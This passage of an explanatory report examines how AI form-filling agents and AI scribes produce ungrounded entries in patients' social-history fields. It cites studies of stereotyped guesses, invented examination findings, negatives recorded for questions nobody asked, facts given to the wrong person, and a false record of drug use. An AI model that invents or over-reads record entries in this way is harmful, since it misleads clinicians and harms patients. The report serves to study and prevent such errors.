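| Low education | 45.5 | 84.1 | 14.9 | 27.0 |
| Low income | 43.2 | 61.1 | 13.2 | 23.1 |
| Ethnic minority | 7.5 | 2.1 | 20.2 | 0 |

Low income and low education are real risk factors for diabetes in China, but Ernie exaggerated them, while Qwen and Baichuan understated them. Baichuan never described a patient with any of the three diseases as belonging to an ethnic minority, which looks like a default to the Han majority. Because the models erred in different directions, a clinic could not apply the same correction to all of them. Inventing a teaching case differs from recording facts about an existing patient, but in both tasks the model supplies social details that nobody gave it.

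A model can fill in a missing detail with the same default every time. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people using only answers to a personality test. Llama 3.2 3B made all of them male, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B made 78 percent male.

Even an accurate rate is not the evidence a form needs about a particular patient, because it cannot separate the patients in the group who are short of food from those who are not, and the field exists to record that difference. If the woman in the example lost her flat last week, her age, sex and insurance are the same as before, so an agent working from them will make the same entry, even though her own answer would have changed. The rate does indicate the odds, which gives a nurse who knows it a better reason to ask about food.

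### A thousand patients whom nobody asked

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients whom nobody has asked about food insecurity. Half belong to a group in which 25 percent are food-insecure, and half to a group in which 5 percent are. That makes 125 cases in the first group and 25 in the second, or 150 in all. The figures are invented, and the example assumes, in the agent's favor, that it knows both rates exactly. The table compares three ways the agent might complete a required yes-or-no field.

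| What the agent enters | Cases found | Cases missed | False "yes" entries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for everyone | 0 | 150 | 0 | 85% |
| "Yes" for the whole higher-rate group, "no" for the rest | 125 | 25 | 375 | 60% |
| Answers drawn at random at each group's rate | About 33 | About 117 | About 117 | 76.5% |

Like entering "steady place to live" for every patient, entering "no" for everyone scores well but finds none of the patients with the problem. Entering "yes" for everyone in the higher-rate group finds 125 of the 150 food-insecure patients but wrongly labels 375 others as food insecure. It misses the other 25 because they are in the lower-rate group and resemble people who have enough to eat.

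The random draw looks the most realistic and is the hardest to catch. The agent enters "yes" for about 125 patients in one group and 25 in the other, which matches the true totals. But within each group, food-insecure patients are no more likely than anyone else to be marked "yes". On average, the entries correctly identify 25 percent of the 125 cases in the first group and 5 percent of the 25 in the second, or 32.5 of the 150 cases. Nearly four in five "yes" entries therefore belong to people who have enough to eat. A manager who compares the clinic's rates with a local survey, whether overall or by group, will see nothing wrong. Checking the entries against other facts could reveal the problem, because within each group, patients marked "yes" would be no more likely than the others to have, for example, diabetes that worsens at the end of the month when money runs out.

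A language model might follow any of these policies. If the software always selects the most probable answer, a model with accurate rates for both groups enters "no" for everyone, since even 25 percent is well below half, and the clinic's records show no patients short of food. If the software samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the same model produces the random draw. To mark the whole higher-rate group "yes", a model would need a stereotype strong enough to push the probability above 50 percent.

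### How a slight preference becomes a uniform entry

Selecting the most probable answer also magnifies small preferences. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, measured this in decision models, which are language models built to choose from a fixed list of options. They give each option a probability so that other software can act on the top answer. An agent filling in a closed-choice field does a similar task. In one test, the models read eight phrases that a child might have written, worded to give no clue to the child's gender, and had to say whether the writer was a girl, a boy or non-binary. Cloudflare's clef-flash answered "girl" 85 percent of the time and IBM's granite-switch 82 percent. When only "girl" and "boy" are compared, clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but "girl" made up 89 percent of its top answers that named either one.

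Adding "can't tell" to the options removed most of these guesses. Four of the six models then chose it for every phrase, and the other two chose it for 92 and 79 percent. In Usman's study, GPT-5.5 also stopped inventing reactions when given an "unknown" value, but many open-weight models did not. Havinga tested only eight phrases and did not check with human readers that they were neutral.

Accepting only confident answers, as the makers of decision models recommend, does not test whether an entry has a source. A high probability can reflect a strong association in the training text as easily as a statement in the patient's chart. Havinga tested a filter that kept an answer only if its probability was at least two-thirds, using the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a standard set of questions about pairs of people. In its ambiguous questions, the text does not say which person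 the question describes, so "unknown" is always right and any answer that names a person is wrong. The filter removed many of the wrong answers, but four models had some left. Among these models' wrong answers, the stereotyped share rose from 76 to 85 percent in both granite-switch and clef-flash, and from 81 to 100 percent in Perplexity's model, where 16 of 43 answers passed the filter. In the fourth model it fell from 72 to 67 percent. The filter worked better on the children's phrases, where only 3 of clef-flash's 123 "girl" answers passed.

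In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) removed the "unknown" option from the BBQ bias benchmark, so models had to name one of two people. An agent faces the same constraint when a required field has no unknown value. Across five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, the models attached negative traits to the low-income person 68 percent of the time. A short cue in the prompt, such as a remark that the user would prefer one group, shifted BBQ answers by 17.7 percentage points on average. An entry based on an assumption about a group may therefore change because of a sentence that has nothing to do with the patient.

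*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on 360 BBQ gender questions, posed as multiple choice, as statements to rate on a scale, and as open questions. The measured bias changed substantially with the format, enough to reverse some rankings. A low bias score on a chat-style test is therefore weak evidence that the same model will show little bias when it completes a form.

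### Experiments with social information

BBQ concerns invented people in everyday scenes. A few experiments use medical or social records, and some of these resemble filling in a form more closely than others.

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study because it measures false entries in an actual social field. Models read the social-history section of hospital notes and classified each patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown. The researchers then counted how often a model entered drug use for patients whose correct classification was "none/unknown." Llama 3.1 70B, working without examples, did so for 66.2 percent of these patients if the note recorded that they drank, and for 28.8 percent if it did not. To test whether the mention of alcohol was responsible, the researchers deleted it from the notes. The rate among the drinkers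 fell to 55.2 percent, so the mention explained only part of the error, and the rest came from something else in those notes.

The same model's errors also differed by gender. Among patients who drank, it wrongly entered drug use for 71.2 percent of the men and 53.7 percent of the women. A smaller Llama model that the researchers had trained on similar notes made fewer errors but still had a gap of about 15 points. Qwen 72B erred more often with women than with men. These comparisons use different patients' notes, which may differ in ways other than gender, so the gap does not prove that the models responded to gender itself.

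Changing the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Instructing Llama 3.1 70B not to make assumptions from demographic or other factors, and to enter "none" if the note did not mention drugs, cut the error rate among drinkers from 66.2 to 40.7 percent. Asking it to reason step by step cut the rate to 33.8 percent, which still leaves a false record of drug use for about one in three drinkers. The study covers only open-weight models from 2024 and earlier, and stronger models may do better. Its labels also combine "none" and "unknown", so it could not detect the opposite error, recording that a patient does not use drugs when nobody has asked.

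*Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding demographic words to a sentence changed how models labelled it. The researchers had models label synthetic sentences by topic, such as employment, housing, transport and social support. They then used GPT-4 to add a race or ethnicity and a gender, so that "widower" might become "Hispanic widower", and compared the labels. ChatGPT's labels changed in 21.5 percent of pairs when the task was to find any social determinant, and in 18.2 percent when it was to find adverse ones. For smaller models that the researchers had trained on clinical notes, labels changed in 14.3 and 9.9 percent of pairs. Labels changed most often for sentences about social support, where ChatGPT changed 27 of 48 in the broader task.

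Those results are historical, since OpenAI replaced the models long ago. They show that an irrelevant descriptor could change a social field even when the sentence contained the evidence, but they do not show what a model enters when the evidence is missing. A changed label may also correct an error or create one, and some changes may come from the rewording, because GPT-4 rewrote the sentences.

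Liu and colleagues also took eight short case descriptions, varied only the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and had the three Chinese models rate 22 statements about each patient on a five-point scale. Ratings of 13 statements varied with at least one of these characteristics. The models judged patients' relationships with other people to be less healthy when the patient belonged to an ethnic minority, had a low income or had no insurance. If an agent did the same when filling in a social support field, two patients with identical transcripts would get different entries because of their insurance. However, the researchers asked the models for opinions about fictional cases, and some of the differences were small. On one case, average agreement with a statement about treating pain was 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women.

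*Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly asked seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one characteristic, and the prompt included the words "all other conditions are equal". The questions covered six areas, including diet, sleep and family history, and the study collected 1,638 outputs, counting repeats and some neutral prompts. When both children had the same risk factor, the models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. Six of the seven models chose the Black child over the White child in most areas, while GPT-5.3 Instant answered "equal" in all six areas.

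Low-income children have higher rates of obesity, so the models' answers may have reflected an accurate group rate. The usual explanation is differences in food, neighbourhood and access to care, but the prompt specified that everything else was equal. Taken literally, that removes most of the reason for the higher rate. On this reading, the models applied the group rate to children whom the prompt had described as exceptions to it. An agent makes the same mistake when it fills in a field based on a patient's insurance.

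The models disagreed about whether rural or urban children were at higher risk. Claude and Qwen gave the higher risk to the rural child in all six areas, while DeepSeek gave it to the urban child in four. These assumptions cannot all be accurate for the same population. If agents filled in fields from a patient's address, a clinic that switched suppliers could get different entries for the same patients. The study measured only related bias, because its questions invited a comparison between groups and none asked a model to record a fact about a patient.

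In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) had nine models infer gender from social facts, the reverse of the usual direction. They took the social information from 958 French clinical notes, replaced gendered words with neutral forms, and asked the models to rate each patient's gender from 1 (female) to 7 (male), where 4 meant "uncertain". Their score is essentially the typical distance from 4, with larger deviations counting for more. It is positive when a model leans towards "male" and has a maximum of 3. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65, although only 52 percent of the patients were men. The two Qwen models mostly avoided gendered answers.

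The models' guesses followed stereotypes. In most models, the odds of a "male" answer rose by factors from 1.36 to 17.64 when the patient was a manual worker, and the odds of a "female" answer rose by factors from 1.58 to 7.97 when the patient was a clerical or service employee. Nine student volunteers did the same task on 100 of the notes. Five relied on similar stereotypes and four mostly stayed neutral. The experiment shows that models connect social circumstances with gender strongly enough to guess a gender when they could answer "uncertain". It does not measure form-filling, because the models were told to predict, and an agent filling in a form would normally know the patient's gender and lack the social facts.

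No published study appears to have isolated whether agents use patients' demographics to fill required social fields. Usman measured invented entries in required fields, but the entries were not about patients. Sakib and colleagues measured false entries in one social field but did not vary the patient's demographics or the form. To test this directly, researchers would give an agent the same transcript many times, with no mention of the social field, and change only facts such as age, ethnicity and insurance in the chart. They would then compare the entries when the form does and does not permit "not asked". Until someone runs that experiment, the claim that agents fill these fields from assumptions about demographic groups is a reasonable inference from related results, and nobody can say how often it happens.

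### When an estimate is better than a blank

A statistician might object that a column of "not asked" wastes information, because the clinic with 1,000 patients knows that one group is five times as likely as the other to be short of food. Researchers often fill gaps in survey data with estimates (imputation), and the resulting totals can be sound. Blanks also do harm if staff overlook the patients who have them or software counts the blanks as "no". Wang, Liu and colleagues worry that a chatbot that always answers "equal" may fail to adapt care for people at high risk because it cannot acknowledge differences between groups.

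The objection is right about one use of the estimate, which is deciding whom to ask first. Suppose the clinic has time to phone 500 of the 1,000 patients. If it picks them at random, it will reach about 75 of the 150 who are food-insecure. If it phones the higher-rate group, it will reach all 125 in that group. With the sensitivity and specificity published for the Hunger Vital Sign, the calls would correctly flag about 121 patients and wrongly flag about 64, whereas marking the whole group "yes" would create 375 false entries. Every flag would also be based on a patient's answer. The 25 food-insecure patients in the lower-rate group would remain marked "not asked", so staff could see that those calls still had to be made.

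Some help does not require an answer for each patient. The clinic could send a list of food banks to all 500 patients in the higher-rate group without recording that any of them is hungry. It should also check clinical notes for statements about patients' circumstances before it relies on estimates. Guevara and colleagues found that their models identified 45 of 48 patients whose notes mentioned an adverse social circumstance, while the diagnosis codes in the same patients' records identified one. They suggest using such models to flag patients who might benefit from a referral to social work.

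An estimate used in this way needs its own field and a label, such as "estimated probability of food insecurity 25 percent, from age and insurance; patient not asked". If the agent enters the estimate as the answer to the question, the record no longer shows that nobody has asked the patient, and a more accurate rate would not fix this. The entry also adds no information, because anyone can work out the estimate again from facts already in the chart.

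The entries can also distort later estimates of each group's rate. If the agent marks everyone in the higher-rate group "yes" and everyone in the other group "no", the clinic's records will show rates of 100 percent and zero. An analyst who later uses those records to plan services, or a developer who trains the next model on them, will mistake the first model's assumption for a finding about patients.

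In the 2011 Test-Achats case, which Havinga cites, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a provision that let insurers charge men and women different prices based on relevant and accurate statistics. The court did not accept the accuracy of a group statistic as sufficient grounds for treating an individual differently. The ruling concerned sex and insurance prices in the EU, so it does not settle what an American clinic may put in a care assessment.

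A model's prediction does not belong in the Hunger Vital Sign field, because readers take an entry there as the patient's own answer. This would be true even if richer data one day let a model predict food insecurity correctly for 95 percent of patients. Predictions that accurate would be very useful for deciding which patients to call.

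## How short conversations and notes are read as saying more than they do

An agent sometimes takes a small detail from the transcript or chart, such as a woman's remark that her nephew drove her to an appointment, and turns it into an entry that claims more than the detail supports. These entries can be harder to catch than ones based only on an assumption about a group, because a reviewer who checks the transcript finds a sentence on the right subject.

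The table gives an invented example of six ways this can happen.

| Kind of over-reading | Line in the call or chart | Resulting entry | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence taken as "no" | "No chest pain? Good, let's go through your tablets." | Denies food insecurity | Nobody asked about food |
| One event generalised | "My nephew drove me last time." | Has reliable transport | The remark covers one trip |
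| Wrong person | "My sister's behind on her rent again." | Behind on rent | The rent is her sister's |
| Old fact presented as current | Chart, 2021: "Staying with a friend since the eviction." | No steady place to live | She may have moved since |
| Withdrawn remark kept | "I live alone. Well, I did, my daughter moved in at Easter." | Lives alone | She corrected herself |
| Misheard word | "I can't afford the heating", transcribed as "I can afford the heating" | Paying for basics: not hard at all | She said the opposite |

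Much of the evidence on these errors comes from AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the clinician to check and sign. Like an agent filling in a form, a scribe has to decide what a conversation established, although it mostly writes prose instead of choosing coded values.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were 57 mock UK primary-care appointments with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 scripts that the researchers wrote. A language model searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, with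 a third settling disagreements, and 618 findings survived. Several searches could find the same error, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. At least one finding survived in 177 notes (31.3 percent).

### Silence taken as an answer

In a clinical note, "denies" conventionally means that somebody asked the patient about a symptom or problem and the patient said no. An agent that writes "denies food insecurity" after a call in which nobody mentioned food has invented both the question and the answer.

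In the study by Fox and colleagues, one group of 20 findings consists of negative answers to questions nobody asked and advice nobody gave. These findings came from eight consultations and involved two of the three scribes. In one case, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the current consultation.

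Physical examinations provide a clear test, because a clinician cannot feel an abdomen or listen to a chest over the phone. Two scribes nevertheless recorded 42 examination findings for ten remote consultations. In one of them, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash. Haysom (2025), in *AI scribes in practice*, collected examples of similar inventions from doctors at a webinar run by Avant, an Australian organisation that gives doctors medico-legal advice. One doctor's scribe made up an entire neurological examination, probably by extrapolating from one or two findings the doctor had mentioned. Neither source establishes the cause, but a note template with a heading for the examination may have the same effect as a required field.

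The scribes also invented basic facts about the patient. They often supplied a name when the recording of it was inaudible, or a sex when nobody had mentioned it. One note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, and another described a man who had said his name was John Smith as a 32-year-old woman. These inventions account for 93 findings from 34 consultations. In a clinic, a scribe connected to the patient's record could look up the name and sex, and would have the date of the visit. The researchers therefore recalculated their headline figure without the invented identities and a group of invented calendar dates, and it fell from 31.3 to 24.8 percent of notes. A connection to the record would help less with social-determinant fields, because the record has no answer to a question nobody has ever asked the patient.

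In a consultation about chest pain, the clinician asked about allergies and the recording did not capture the reply. The note still listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead a later clinician to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. An unclear reply should be entered as unknown, whether the question is about allergies or housing.

Patients may also have reasons for staying silent. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a poll of 4,039 adults commissioned by the patient watchdog for England. It found that 48 percent were comfortable with a scribe during a routine health check, 28 percent when discussing mental health and 23 percent when discussing domestic abuse. One patient who learned afterwards that a GP had used a scribe would have withheld some information had they known. A woman who does not mention trouble at home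 during a recorded call may simply not want software to record it.

### Remarks made firmer or given to the wrong person

Fox and colleagues have no category for generalising from a single event. Their closest category covers plans or possibilities that the note presents as done or definite. In one consultation, a clinician still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as performed that day. In another, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, but the note listed both as prescribed.

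The models that reviewed the proposed errors upheld only 4.5 percent of those in this category, the lowest share of any, compared with 32.2 percent for wrong doses and measurements. A dose can be checked directly against the transcript, but deciding whether a remark justifies a firm statement takes judgement. Recording "reliable transport" on the basis of one lift is an error that takes such judgement to identify. An automated audit that rejects every debatable finding would probably miss many such entries, so a low count would not show that they are rare.

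A good set of labels can prevent some of these unsupported inferences. Wang and colleagues, who extracted social facts from hospital notes, used one label for patients who live with someone or come to appointments with someone, and another for patients with good social support. Under that scheme, a nephew driving his aunt to the clinic counts as evidence for the first label but doesn't establish that she can rely on him.

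Facts about other people can end up in the patient's record in two ways. A scribe may confuse the people the patient talks about, as when one recorded a grandmother's breast cancer as the mother's. Fox and colleagues count 18 findings of this kind, but all of them come from one consultation and one scribe, so they don't show how often the error happens. A scribe may also confuse the speakers. One doctor at Avant's webinar sometimes told patients about plans for a holiday or house move, and the scribe recorded these plans as the patient's. On a form with a housing field, the doctor's move could be recorded as the patient's.

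### Old facts, withdrawn remarks and misheard words

An agent that reads the chart can present an old entry as current, which the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested could not do because they had no access to patients' records. Wang and colleagues took their test passages from notes with a median date of 2016. "Lives with husband" in such a note describes the patient's home on the day of the note, and ten years later she may be widowed or divorced. Wang and colleagues instructed their models to extract only current facts, but a model that is given a short passage without its date can determine only whether the fact was current at the time of writing.

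A recent note can also contain old information, because clinicians often copy text from one note into the next. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found 54 to 78 percent duplication between successive notes in hospital records. A statement about housing may therefore appear in last month's note even though nobody has asked the patient about it for years.

People correct themselves in conversation, and a summary has to use the correction. In one of the simulated US visits, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace. Two scribes' notes recorded the thumb splint as the treatment given. Fox and colleagues found that this error didn't fit the published classifications, because the clinician did mention the splint and the scribe did not reverse a "yes" or "no". Their 11 findings of this error all come from this consultation and represent only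 about two distinct errors. Patients may well correct themselves on social questions too, for instance by answering "fine" when asked about money and then mentioning an unpaid electricity bill.

Misheard or dropped words can reverse a meaning or change a social fact. One doctor at the webinar reported that a scribe recorded a patient's workplace as a "sweatshop" instead of an "abattoir", and another had seen a letter that left out the word "not" and so said a patient had epilepsy. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition.

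If the error arises when software converts speech to text, an agent that receives only the transcript cannot detect it. In the example about heating, the transcript supports the entry "not hard at all", but the entry is false. Finding the mistake would require checking the recording or asking the patient.

### Inventions and misreadings

Except for entries based on a faulty transcript, all of these errors are ungrounded. The agent may invent an entry, such as recording steady housing after a call in which nobody mentioned housing, or it may misread real evidence, such as recording the sister's rent arrears as the patient's.

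Fox and colleagues sort their findings differently, but most of the relevant groups fit one description or the other.

| Group of findings | Findings | Consultations | Invention or misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name or sex | 93 | 34 | Mostly invention |
| Examination findings from remote consultations | 42 | 10 | Both |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | Misreading |
| Details of symptoms, such as their timing or effect on sleep | 28 | 12 | Both |
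| Unasked negatives and advice nobody gave | 20 | 8 | Both |
| Illness assigned to the wrong relative | 18 | 1 | Misreading |
| Swelling or redness wrongly recorded as denied | 16 | 4 | Misreading |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | Misreading |

The examination findings belong under both headings because a patient may have described a rash over the phone, which is real evidence, but the claim that the clinician saw it is invented. The same thing happens in a social-determinant field when an agent records a care manager's impression that a patient "seems to be managing" as the patient's own answer to a question about money.

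A reviewer can catch an invented entry by asking for the passage that supports it, because there isn't one. A misread entry has a real passage behind it, so a check that looks only for a matching quotation would miss the error. The reviewer has to read the passage and decide whether it concerns the right person, the right period and the question on the form.

Inventing a value and misreading the source probably also have different causes. Allowing "not asked" gives an agent an alternative to inventing a value. But an agent that has mistaken the sister's arrears for the patient's treats the question as answered, so it has no reason to choose that option.

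It can be hard to tell from the finished record whether a scribe distorted something that was said or invented it. The Next Web argues that the reported cases in England involve real sentences that scribes rendered slightly wrong, and that no invented fact misled anyone. The missing "null" fits that account, but the article also describes a note containing a doctor's instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

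### Errors that patients found

A widely reported case from Australia concerns drug use, which clinicians usually record as part of a patient's social history. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) retells an interview that the patient, Rebecca Green, gave to the Australian broadcaster ABC. Green agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe at her first appointment. After surgery for kidney stones, she read the urologist's letter to her family doctor, which said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green says she has never taken psychedelic mushrooms.

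She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that the reference to illegal drugs would affect her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not determine how the mention of mushrooms had got into it and thought that the dictation or transcription had gone wrong. Without the recording, nobody can tell whether the scribe misheard a word or made up the statement. The case shows how one false social fact can support a second error, since the letter attributed a physical symptom to the supposed drug use.

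Patients had told Healthwatch's local branches about errors in their records, so Healthwatch collected 44 accounts through an open survey. Several people found mistakes that a health professional had missed. One of them, who worked in health care, noticed a false diagnosis in a summary. Another, who has a communication disability, found that the notes did not match what they remembered or had meant to say. An agent might have particular trouble with such a patient's answers to social questions, because it may have to interpret a brief or indirect reply.

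These accounts cannot show how common the errors are, because people with a complaint are more likely to answer an open survey. They also include only errors that somebody noticed. Green found hers because she read a letter about her own surgery. An entry in a coded field that never appears in a letter is much easier to miss.

Doctors also make mistakes in notes, and Healthwatch considers it unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which scribes' notes were consistently worse than those written by humans, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. According to Fox and colleagues, the study compared eleven scribes with eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases. However, the raters scored the quality of the notes rather than counting false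 statements. Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe company's comparison, in which raters found invented content in 31 percent of its product's notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes on the same visits.

### Finding social facts in clinical notes

Agents also fill in forms from existing notes. If a scribe wrote the note, errors in it can pass into the form, where the note then appears to support them. An agent that reads "denies food insecurity" in a signed note will enter "no", and a reviewer who checks the entry against the note will find that it matches, even if the note is wrong.

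Notes can also omit social information that came up in the conversation. One doctor at Avant's webinar found that the scribe was good at removing small talk but sometimes neglected social history. Patients often mention their living conditions in small talk, as the woman in the running example did when she brought up her nephew. Fox and colleagues have no separate category for social history, but they found 16 omissions of advice about work and sick notes across eight consultations. In one, the clinician told the patient, a nurse, to stay off work, but the plan in the note left this out. An agent that sees only the note has no evidence that the conversation covered the subject.

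Wang and colleagues measured how accurately software can find social facts in human-written notes. They compared a system of hand-written rules with seven OpenAI models on 226 short passages, and scored them on naming the general topic, such as housing or food, and on naming the specific circumstance. The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported facts that are correct, with recall, the share of actual facts that the system finds. It reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

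For general topics, the rules had a precision of 0.96 but a recall of 0.68, so they were rarely wrong but missed about a third of the topics. The best language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.89. Combining the rules with a language model raised the F1 score to 0.92, with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.93, so about 7 in every 100 topics the combined system reported were wrong.

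Filling in a form requires identifying the patient's specific circumstances as well as the general topic. On the passages Wang and colleagues used for development, the rules had a precision of 0.92 for general topics but only 0.64 for specific circumstances. They usually identified passages about housing correctly, for example, but often got the patient's housing situation wrong. The language models were much better at identifying specific circumstances, and the best, o4-mini, had an F1 score of 0.88.

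Human readers also find the details harder than the topic. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the two annotators was 0.95 for topics and 0.84 for specific circumstances. It fell to 0.78 when they also had to mark each fact's context, including whose it was and whether it was current. An agent misses these distinctions when it assigns a relative's fact to the patient or treats an old one as current.

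The test mainly measures misreading, because Wang and colleagues used keywords and other patterns to select passages that probably contained social information. They also chose about the same number of passages for each circumstance, so rare problems appear far more often than in ordinary notes. An agent that reads a whole chart reads many more passages with nothing relevant, and each is another chance to report a fact that isn't there.

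Suppose a model finds 90 percent of the statements about housing, but also reports a housing statement in 5 percent of the passages that don't contain one. These invented figures show how much the choice of text matters.

| Text the model reads | Passages about the patient's housing | Correct reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected passages | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
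| 1,000 passages from whole charts | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The model is equally good in both rows, but its precision is much lower in the second because real statements about housing are rare there, and most of its reports come from passages about something else. A clinic that wants to use a published precision figure therefore needs to know whether the researchers tested the model on whole charts, social-history sections or selected passages. Wang and colleagues' system would also select passages when in use, which should limit the problem.

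### Why the published error rates cannot be compared

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries written by language models, gives a range of 1.47 to 61.6 percent for published rates of invented content. The lowest figure matches the one in Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. According to Fox and colleagues, 50 doctors in that study checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and found that 1.47 percent contained invented content. They also found that the notes left out 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and Fox and colleagues describe the study as vendor-affiliated.

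The rates of 1.47 percent and 31.3 percent can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of notes. If each sentence had an independent 1.47 percent chance of containing an invention, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contained at least one would be 1 − 0.9853ⁿ, which is 14 percent for 10 sentences, 26 percent for 20 and 45 percent for 40. Real errors tend to cluster in particular notes, which lowers these figures, so converting one rate into the other requires the original data.

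Studies with the same unit may still count different things. *Accuracy and safety of AI-enabled scribe technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 31 of 44 draft notes, or 70 percent, with an average of 2.9 errors per note. Omissions made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's, while additions made up only 4 and 11 percent. In the study by Fox and colleagues, 23.1 percent of the findings were omissions and 29.3 percent were additions. An addition may put an ungrounded entry in the record, whereas an omission leaves a gap, so the total number of errors is a poor guide to how often a scribe invents facts.

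The reviewers' standard can matter more than either of these. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, and had the same model judge them under two instructions. The model upheld 9.3 percent when told to refute an error if it reasonably could, and 79 percent when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of those same notes with at least one error rose from 27.8 to 96.5 percent.

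Clinicians seem to lean towards the lenient standard. Two of them reviewed samples without knowing which findings had survived, and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 of those drawn from the 618 survivors. They also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be genuine errors. Either the strict standard discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which from these checks. They work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, but they have published their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the analysis.

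For social-determinant fields, the most important choice evaluators make is whether to accept inferences. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's study in which the rate of flagged content in the same notes fell from 35.2 to 9.1 percent when clinically reasonable inferences were counted as supported. Under that rule, "has reliable transport" might pass as a reasonable inference from the nephew's lift. A scribe could therefore appear to make about a quarter as many errors because its evaluators accept entries that a strict reader would reject.

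Rates per field are also complicated by the fact that most fields on a form may be easy. Suppose an agent completes 100 forms with 50 fields each, of which 5 are social-determinant fields. The care managers asked every social question except one on each of 50 forms. The agent invents answers to 40 of the 50 unasked questions and gets everything else right.

| What the 40 errors are divided by | Error rate |
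|---|---|
| All 5,000 fields | 0.8% |
| The 500 social-determinant fields | 8% |
| The 100 forms | 40% |
| The 50 fields for questions nobody asked | 80% |

All four rates are correct, but only the last shows what the agent does when it has no answer. The others would fall if the care managers asked more questions, even if the agent remained just as likely to invent a missing answer. To calculate the last rate, evaluators have to identify every question that nobody asked, including those where the agent correctly entered an unknown value. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes flagged a missing detail instead of inventing one, so the last rate cannot be calculated from their results.

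## Rules that tie every entry to a source

An agent can turn one lift from a nephew into "has reliable transport" because nothing requires it to show evidence for the entry. Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, wrote a rule that requires such evidence in records about battery datasets. Their system collects published data on how batteries age, and its agents use web pages and papers to fill in facts about each dataset, such as the battery's chemistry and capacity. The researchers feared that an agent would guess the chemistry from a dataset's name, much as an agent in a clinic might guess a patient's finances from her insurance.

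### The grounding constraint

For each field, the agent returns a value *v*, a quoted passage *e*, the source *s* that contains the passage, and a confidence score. The symbol ⊥ stands for an unknown value. The grounding constraint allows an entry only if

*v* = ⊥, or *e* occurs in *s* and *e* entails *v*.

An agent would need a passage that actually appears in the transcript and establishes the answer before it could enter "often true" for a hunger question. It could not rely on high confidence or general knowledge instead, and the BatteryLake agents may not use general knowledge to fill a gap.

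Zhu and colleagues compare each entry with a correct record, which is ⊥ when no source gives the answer. They distinguish correct values, incorrect values, correct abstentions, and hallucinations. A hallucination is any value entered where the correct record is ⊥, so a guess with no source counts as one even if it happens to be true. They have no separate name for cases where the agent abstains even though the source gives the answer.

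An agent could satisfy the constraint by leaving the whole form blank, so Zhu and colleagues add a second goal of filling as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among filled fields below a limit.

Their scheme requires no evidence for ⊥, which is too lenient for a care assessment. "Declined" records a reply, so it should come with a quotation like any other answer. "Not asked" is a claim about the whole conversation, so no quotation can support it, and checking it means searching the entire transcript for the question.

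### What code can check

Software can test whether a passage occurs in a source by comparing characters. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a strict version, in which a quotation must appear unbroken in the cited passage after the code has standardised dashes, quotation marks and spaces. The quotation must also have at least two words and eight characters. That minimum would exclude many interview answers, such as a patient's "No". A quotation from a phone call should include the question, since "No" supports nothing by itself.

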